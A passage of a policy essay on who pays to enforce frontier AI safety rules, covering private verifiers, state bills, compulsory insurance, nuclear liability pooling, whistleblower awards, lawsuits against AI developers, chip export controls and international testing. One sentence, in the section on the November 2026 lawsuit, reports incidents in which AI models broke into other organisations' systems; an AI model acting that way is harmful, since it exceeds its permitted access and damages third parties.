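The government could leave routine checks to private verifiers and do the most critical ones itself. A private auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, kept proper records and restricted access to its model weights, and a second auditor can easily repeat these checks. Public employees may be better placed to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Some of the necessary knowledge is classified, a mistake could be irreversible, and public employees don't need the developer to hire them again.

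Bova and colleagues' simulations give this argument some support. They compared the private market with a government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government regulator deterred all unsafe behaviour where society would want companies to be safe, while the market deterred only part of it. But the government regulator also slowed companies down when the risks were low. On balance they favoured the market, but they also found that excessive regulation matters much less when a disaster would mostly harm outsiders, as the catastrophes covered by the FRONTIER Act would.

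The comparison assumes that a government can match private regulators' skills, which the EU AI Office's hiring problems make doubtful. Public inspectors also depend on politicians for their budgets. A cautious government might therefore reserve only a few tests for its own staff. The United States could build on a June 2026 White House order that set up a way for some developers to share models with the government before release, so that it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. But developers take part voluntarily, and the FRONTIER Act would not make government testing compulsory.

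A government that left all testing to private verifiers would still need experts to judge their work. The bill gives Commerce that job, though licensed verifiers would also carry out the extra assessments Commerce could order.

### What happened in the states

State versions of the idea have mostly offered companies a reward for verification instead of requiring it:

| Proposal | Does a company have to take part? | Reward for passing | Who approves verifiers | Outcome |
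|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Protection from some lawsuits | Attorney general | Failed |
| Virginia SB 384 | Not settled | Not settled | State technology agency, in the original version | Became a study |
| Connecticut pilot | No | A seal of approval and some help in court | Department of Consumer Protection | Passed |

AI Frontiers reports that Fathom backed California's bill, which would have given developers protection from liability if they met a private organisation's standards. This would have shifted part of the cost of AI harms to the victims. If a developer paid $500,000 for verification and expected to save $2 million in damages, it would gain $1.5 million, while victims would receive $2 million less. The bill could still have benefited the public if verification prevented enough harm, but a lenient verifier would have given developers the same protection for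 less effort.

The original version of Virginia's bill would have set up a licensing system, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The version that passed, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, only required a commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether the risks can be measured reliably and what a verification system would cost the state. Fathom (2026) reports votes of 84–14 and 40–0. A study is easy to support because it doesn't commit anyone to paying for enforcement.

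Connecticut went furthest. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers, and Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will run for four years. Certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't protect it completely, so a careless company could still lose a case. Because participation is voluntary, the pilot might survive the FRONTIER Act, which blocks state laws that impose new obligations on developers.

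A summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) adds that a policy institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. The institute may find it hard to tell whether verification makes companies safer, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer. It could learn more if a second team repeated some of the verifiers' tests, but that would need funding.

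## Insurers, informants and plaintiffs as enforcers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that approved a dangerous model could lose its licence. An insurer that made the same mistake would have to pay for part of the damage, which gives it a stronger reason to inspect the model carefully. As in the earlier example of ten developers, a party with enough at stake will pay for inspections on its own. Lawmakers can create such a stake by making insurers pay for accidents, promising informants a share of the penalty, or letting plaintiffs sue.

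### Compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed compulsory liability insurance in the AI Frontiers essay that criticised letting developers choose their verifiers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover for each developer and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would judge whether a model was safe when they set their prices, using their own specialists or an outside evaluator, so the government wouldn't have to.

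Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million accident, and its insurer would pay for all of it. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year. Better containment would cost the developer $3 million and halve the risk, saving the insurer $5 million. If the insurer offers a $4 million discount for it, both gain $1 million. The insurer then has a reason to spend some of its gain checking that the containment works.

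Policies would run for a year and cover everything the developer does. A major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's weights, would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk. Weil expects insurers to charge more for systems they can't evaluate, which would reward developers for being open. Developers would pay for the monitoring through their premiums but would get no liability shield in return, whereas California's failed SB 813 would have given them one.

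The plan depends on liability law. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that an American developer generally has to pay only if it neglected well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. A new technology may have few such precautions. If victims could recover only a fifth of the damage in the example, containment would save the insurer $1 million, and the insurer would no longer offer a discount large enough to cover the cost of containment.

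An insurer may also pay for safety measures that no single customer would buy. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects its neighbours too, so a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains more from it than the owner does. Similarly, a new safety test that costs $4 million and prevents $1 million in claims at each of five developers is worth buying for an insurer that covers all five. If five insurers cover one developer each, each waits for another to buy the test. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

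Insurers don't always monitor their customers well. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on cyber insurance. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security, and arguably helped to finance further attacks by paying ransoms for their customers. CSIS thinks AI insurance could do better if licensed verifiers supplied the information insurers lack. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, sponsored CSIS's research.

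### Losses too large or too closely linked

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the limit of its policy. Suppose a $3 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 0.02% to 0.01%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But if the policy pays at most $500 million, the precaution saves the insurer only $50,000 in expected claims.

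Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, so the plan would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. Weil adds that many precautions against ordinary accidents, such as stronger containment, also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests making insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI catastrophes, as the federal government already does for terrorist attacks. This would produce useful estimates but would not give insurers more money to pay claims.

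Losses can also be uninsurable because they happen together. If a thousand unrelated companies each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, their insurer expects about ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If the companies all use the same AI model, and its failure would cause all their claims at once, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

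CSIS reports that insurers are already withdrawing cover for AI. In 2026, more than 60 of them applied to exclude AI from business policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Specialist AI policies paid at most $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, far below the claims it faced. The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, so they are weaker evidence of whether insurers would cover developers under a compulsory scheme.

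Some experts are more optimistic. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that by 2030 insurers could offer policies that pay out billions of dollars, if the industry coordinates. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. But a law requiring cover that nobody would sell would in effect ban frontier development. Weil doesn't mind if high premiums slow down a dangerous developer. That argument is weaker when premiums are high only because insurers lack data, since a careful developer would have to stop too.

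Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer may insure itself through a subsidiary, an option CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have explored. If the subsidiary keeps the risk, no outside insurer has money at stake or a reason to inspect the developer.

### How American nuclear plants share losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes American nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents. Each plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In a $5 billion accident, the plant's own insurance would cover the first $500 million, and the owners would pay about $47 million per reactor to cover the rest.

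The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) estimates that the system can pay at most about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor, including a 5% surcharge. Congress would decide how to handle any further damage. The cap could matter because the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Compensation for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy, while supporters say the system gives victims dependable compensation. No American accident has yet been expensive enough to draw on the layer of coverage shared among reactor operators. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which produced the most claims, cost insurers about $71 million.

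Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that sharing liability among AI developers would encourage them to monitor each other. Nuclear operators did set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after Three Mile Island, although they also feared that another accident could close the whole industry.

AI developers that pool their losses can still free ride. Suppose five developers share losses equally, and a $2 million inspection of one of them would prevent $5 million in expected losses. Each would save $1 million, so none would pay for the inspection alone. The manager of the pool would need the power to charge all five for it.

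The nuclear system would also need changes before it could work for AI. CSIS notes that reactors are in known locations and an accident happens in one place, while a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once. A law would have to define which losses counted as a single AI accident. Trout (2024) proposes that the government itself insure developers, make participation compulsory and base premiums on risk, but concedes that even a government could not pay for an existential disaster.

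### Paying informants

Employees often know about a breach long before an insurer does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays for such information. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it must give 10–30% of the money collected to people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Congress funds these awards from offenders' penalties rather than from taxes.

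The totals vary greatly from year to year:

| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The figures come from two law firms that represent whistleblowers, in Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) and Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). Despite the latest rise, Smoak considers the SEC less generous than it used to be. The SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

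AI safety laws generally protect informants without paying them. California's SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in Congress, would let workers who face retaliation seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay, but it also offers no reward for reporting.

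An engineer who cares only about money should report a breach if

*q* × *s* × *F* > (1 − *r*) × *L*

where *q* is the chance that the report leads to an award, *s* is the engineer's share of the penalty *F*, *L* is the income lost by reporting, and *r* is the proportion of that income that legal protection restores. Suppose the engineer would earn $400,000 a year less for three years, so *L* is $1.2 million, and *s* is 20%. The table shows how likely an award must be before reporting pays:

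| Penalty | Award | No protection | Protection restores half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Never pays | Never pays |
| $5 million | $1 million | Never pays | Above 60% |
| $20 million | $4 million | Above 30% | Above 15% |
| $100 million | $20 million | Above 6% | Above 3% |

Protection alone leaves the engineer $600,000 worse off. Some people will report anyway because they are worried or angry, but they stand to lose far more than New York's unpaid complainants did.

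Whistleblower awards work only when penalties are large. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a case about a single violation would not pass the SEC's threshold for an award. Adding a 30% award to SB 53 would achieve little unless California also raised the penalty. Some employees of AI developers may already qualify for SEC awards, since a developer that lies to investors about its safety tests could be breaking securities law.

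### Can paid enforcers do too much?

A private right of action lets someone other than the government sue over a breach. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't provide one for breaches of developers' main safety duties, so the state has to bring the case. Other laws let a private person sue on the government's behalf. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues over fraud against the federal government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. A developer that lied about safety tests to win a federal contract might face such a suit.

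In a 1974 article, Becker and Stigler proposed letting private enforcers compete to catch offenders and keep the fines. They thought this could reduce corruption. An official on a fixed salary might accept $200,000 to drop a case that would bring a $1 million fine, but someone entitled to the whole fine would not.

William Landes and Richard Posner replied in 1975 that private enforcers could enforce the law too aggressively. Suppose a breach causes $1 million in harm. A government can deter it cheaply with a $10 million fine and a 10% chance of detection. Private enforcers who kept the fine, however, might hire enough investigators to catch 40% of offenders. The expected penalty would rise from $1 million to $4 million, and companies might give up useful activities that come close to a breach. Lowering the fine would reduce the incentive to investigate, but the government would lose the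 savings from combining high fines with little detection.

The SEC's system avoids some of this difficulty by paying informants only part of the penalty, so the government can deter violations with a large fine without offering an equally large reward.

The economist Mitchell Polinsky showed in 1980 that private enforcers can also do too little, because they count the fines they collect and ignore the harm they prevent. If a breach costs $3 million to prove and carries a $1 million fine, nobody will pursue it for profit, even if the case would prevent $50 million in harm. Too little enforcement seems the likelier problem for AI safety rules, since breaches are hard to prove and state penalties are low. Landes and Posner's warning about excessive enforcement applies better to paperwork rules with large daily fines.

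### The suit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofits have asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

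The complaint cites warnings from the companies' own leaders and recent incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. It also quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

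California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may count staff time diverted to fighting a harmful practice as such a loss, and this could help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge that developing these models is unlawful or unfair, and that a court should halt it when Congress has not.

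The nonprofits have little financial stake in the result, because the law doesn't let them claim damages. They may recover their legal fees if they win. If the case costs $3 million and has a 10% chance of success, they would get back $300,000 on average. They therefore resemble the groups that grade AI companies for free more than the profit-seeking enforcers Becker and Stigler had in mind.

Plaintiffs with more money at stake may want the opposite result. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit that accuses the companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. American antitrust law generally lets injured customers claim three times their losses. A private right of action gives people a reason to enforce their own interests, which don't always include safety.

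### Acting before the damage

Most lawsuits begin after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. The nonprofits are seeking a court order to prevent such harm, and so is Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the judge in September to bar new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause.

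Weil would also let courts award extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that could have happened. If an accident caused $1 million in damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion more, the developer could owe another $50 million. This would make a developer pay for some risks that would bankrupt it if they came true. But juries would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened, and developers would have another reason to hide near misses.

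Insurers and informants can act earlier. An insurer can demand fixes before it renews a policy, and an employee can report a skipped test before the model's release. If the award is a percentage of the penalty, however, an employee might delay reporting a breach so that the penalty grows. The SEC can cut an award if the informant delayed unreasonably. An AI law could instead provide a fixed payment for early warnings, which would also reward reports that prevented a fine altogether.

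### False reports and secret settlements

Awards may attract false or worthless reports. The SEC pays only after a successful case, so a false report earns nothing unless it fools the agency, but the agency still has to read it. If screening a report costs $2,000 and one in 50 leads to a case, the agency spends $100,000 on screening per case. That is a small fraction of a $20 million penalty but 200 times a $500 fine like New York City's.

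Settlements can also keep safety evidence secret. Suppose an injured customer has a claim worth $2 million and the developer offers $3 million in return for secrecy about a dangerous fault. The customer gains by accepting, but other users and regulators lose evidence that could have protected them. Dattani and co-authors note that most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

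Lawmakers can limit settlements that keep evidence from regulators. The government must consent before a private plaintiff drops a False Claims Act case, and SEC rules prohibit agreements that stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. An AI law could require the parties to send evidence of a serious safety fault to a regulator before they settle. Some victims would receive less, because the developer would no longer pay extra to keep that evidence from the regulator.

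## Chip export controls and enforcement by a single state

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 because it believes that Chinese models trained on them could threaten its security. It therefore already has a stake in enforcement, whereas insurers, informants and plaintiffs enforce rules when lawmakers give them one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the controls at American taxpayers' expense, although allied countries also benefit if the controls work.

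### The rules in December 2026

An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or to other countries under an American arms embargo. Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A seller can ship at most half as much of a product to China as it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory must confirm what the chips can do.

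In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules on computing power outside China, because a company that rents chips in a foreign data centre can train a model without importing them. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, which takes more than 570 H200s to reach.

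| Who wants the chips | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buyer in China, H200 or weaker | Licence, considered case by case |
| Buyer in China, stronger chips | Licence, normally refused |
| Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Licence, normally refused |
| Data centre renting significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence, considered case by case |
| Buyer in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer or its parent is American |

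### Twenty-five officers abroad

The Bureau's resources have grown quickly from a low level:

| Fiscal year | Enforcement unit | Whole Bureau | Officers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million | About $190 million | 12 |
| 2026 | $122 million | $235 million | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301 million | $450 million | 65 |

The enforcement figures come from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) and *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), each by one of the Bureau's leaders. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the totals for 2026 and 2027. The figure of 12 officers comes from *BIS head defends budget hike request* (Axios, 2025), which may not count exactly the same jobs as Kessler does.

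The Bureau's enforcement unit gets about $30 million a quarter, and it also has to police exports unrelated to AI. By comparison, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from selling less advanced chips to China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

Both the White House and Congress have limited the Bureau's funding. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that in March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, or 10.5% of the Bureau's budget. For 2026, the White House asked for $303 million and Congress provided $235 million. The two now seem closer to agreement, since the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for 2027.

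### How many chips get through

CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers all smuggling through 2025 and estimates a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Indictments and investigative reporting already point to nearly 300,000, so the lower end is right only if almost no smuggling has gone unnoticed.

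The median would be about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's count. It would be closer to a quarter of the total in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which is 2.8 million H100-equivalents and includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded as exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but some of it may arise because countries often classify goods that pass through a third country differently. The combined evidence makes it very likely that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is much weaker on whether the true number is nearer 300,000 or a million.

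### Large fines, but mostly for other products

Kessler told Congress that the Bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest recent penalties did not involve AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, Cadence $95 million over chip design software, and Bosch $36 million over microelectronics and automotive software.

In AI chip cases, prosecutors have mostly charged individuals and smaller firms. They brought smuggling cases in Texas and Florida, and in March 2026 they charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, about 20 times the enforcement unit's budget for the year. The $2.5 billion figure comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report.

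The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Peters considers this too low and contrasts it with the penalty of about $1.2 million per violation for arms exports. But twice the value exceeds $1.2 million for any shipment worth more than $600,000, so the comparison matters little for large chip sales.

Suppose a trader makes $30 million by diverting $100 million of chips. The maximum penalty is $200 million, so a 15% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the trader. But if the trading company owns only $5 million, no fine can deter it. In such cases, criminal charges against the people involved matter more, and so do legal obligations on large sellers, which have assets to lose.

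Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that more agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal year 2025, the enforcement unit cost $87 million and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. That is a good return on average, but the next agent might bring in less. An agent who spends a year stopping a smuggler with no assets may also do more for security than one who wins a large settlement over software.

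### Does the main beneficiary pay enough?

Olson's theory predicts that a country with enough at stake will pay for enforcement alone, as the United States does. But it also predicts that the country will keep spending as long as an extra dollar brings it more than a dollar of benefit. By the Bureau's own account, the United States spends far less than that, since Kessler said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

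If the extra $179 million requested for 2027 kept 50,000 more chips a year out of China, it would cost about $3,600 per chip, a small fraction of an advanced chip's price. If the government values the controls as highly as its officials say, this is worth paying even if no ally contributes. Free riding by allies therefore can't explain the underfunding.

A better explanation is that the American government wants to limit China's computing power but also wants American companies to sell chips. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate that the January rule would allow sales equivalent to 900,000 H200s. This is more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. A planned 25% charge on the sales would also give the government a financial reason to approve them, though the post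 calls the charge's legal basis debatable. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so sales never came close to 900,000.

The Bureau defends the January rule on the grounds that American leadership in AI itself benefits national security. On that view, selling older chips is a different way of pursuing security rather than a failure to enforce the rules. The argument is reasonable for chips that China could soon replace with its own, but weaker for other chips.

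Besides the January rule, the Bureau made another retreat in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Industry and allies had protested against the rule. Exporters were then unsure whether they still needed licences to supply Chinese subsidiaries abroad. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau settled the question only on 31 May 2026. Even a well-staffed agency would struggle to prosecute sellers under a rule whose status was unclear for a year.

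Industry influence probably contributed too. Faisal reports that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure from the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, said the company had spent $5 million on the campaign.

Lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into suspected chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The November rule came out during this controversy. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, so the Bureau, which has to enforce the rule, may have had little say in it.

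### Making sellers and other countries check

The Bureau has 25 officers abroad, too few to inspect every data centre, so it makes sellers do much of the checking. Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns their customers. Without that duty, sellers would benefit from asking few questions whenever a rule applies only if they know about a prohibited use.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved logistics companies, which would report to the Bureau. This would move more of the cost to the industry, but the Bureau would still have to check the companies it approved.

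Foreign governments have less reason to help, although smugglers can route chips through whichever country checks least. Suppose proper customs checks would cost a transit country $10 million a year and bring it only $1 million in benefits. It won't pay for them voluntarily. But if neglecting them carries a 10% yearly chance of American trade restrictions that would cost it $200 million, the expected penalty is $20 million a year, and the checks become worthwhile.

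The November rule contains this kind of threat. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The United States would also lose trade if it carried out the threat, so the threat is less credible against an important partner. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries. Without that evidence, a listed government can't easily tell how to get off the list.

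Paying for more American officers abroad avoids both problems. An inspector may do more good in the country that smugglers use than at home, as in the earlier example of a strict and a lax country.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips as possible methods.

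A signal can show roughly where a chip is because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. If the reply takes *t* seconds to arrive, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. If a chip doesn't reply at all, someone has to find out whether it is in China or merely switched off. Tracking therefore helps inspectors decide where to look but doesn't replace them. Governments might also use such signals to verify a treaty.

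The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Faisal reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures. One would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

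The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its tracking software, which makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible.

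The cost of tracking is a weaker objection than it first appears. If tracking added $100 to the price of a $30,000 chip, the price would rise by a third of 1%. For a million chips, that comes to $100 million, not far below the Bureau's entire enforcement budget for 2026. Chipmakers and their customers would pay for this monitoring, which taxpayers have been reluctant to fund.

The security objection is more serious. A tracking system gives hackers another target, and foreign buyers, who can't easily confirm that a chip reports only its location, may fear that Washington could use the system to spy on them or disable their chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an early draft did not require kill switches and banned features that would weaken cybersecurity, but warns that such laws could still erode trust in American chips.

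Chipmakers also fear losing exports. Three companies that develop location technology argue that reliable tracking would increase sales by speeding up export approvals, though these companies would themselves profit from the law. Some of the lost exports would be sales that the controls are meant to stop. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents, at an assumed $25,000 each, chipmakers and their distributors sold about $16 billion of chips that ended up in China illegally. As long as chips are scarce, chipmakers could sell most of these chips to other buyers.

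## International inspection and how states would share its cost

The United States can restrict chip exports on its own because American companies design the most advanced chips, but no government can inspect AI developers worldwide unless each country lets the inspectors in. Several groups of governments proposed international checks in 2026 but did not settle who would pay for them.

### Test results that other countries use for free

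Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The British science and technology department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million, equal to half the £240 million planned for those four years.

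Congress set aside about $10 million in fiscal year 2026 for the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is roughly an eighth of the British institute's planned £60 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

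Most of the leading developers are American, yet Britain, with a fifth of America's population, spends more than the United States on testing their models. This is the reverse of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. Britain may be paying partly for benefits it can keep for itself, such as early access to models and influence over technical standards.

Suppose the institute prevents £5 billion of harm a year worldwide. If that harm would have been spread evenly over the world's population, Britain's share is about £42 million, less than the institute costs. If it would have been in proportion to economic output, Britain's share is about £150 million. The institute is therefore easier to justify on national grounds if it prevents attacks on banks than if it prevents pandemics.

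Nine countries and the European Union set up a network of such institutes in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and sometimes test models together, but each pays for its own work and the network can't compel anyone to cooperate. They also can't share everything. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also advances AI capabilities, so sharing it can conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. For example, a detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon might be useful to someone trying to build one.

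### The proposals of 2026

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), backed by about 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. By 25 September, 26 countries supported the appeal, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

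UN Secretary-General António Guterres had argued a few days earlier that isolated pauses nobody could verify would not solve the problem, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he called on governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to get governments to finish it.

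Some leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, back the Paris Call of 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would be a public good. But the declaration contains no deadlines, common risk limits or budget, and developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

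### How nuclear inspectors get their money

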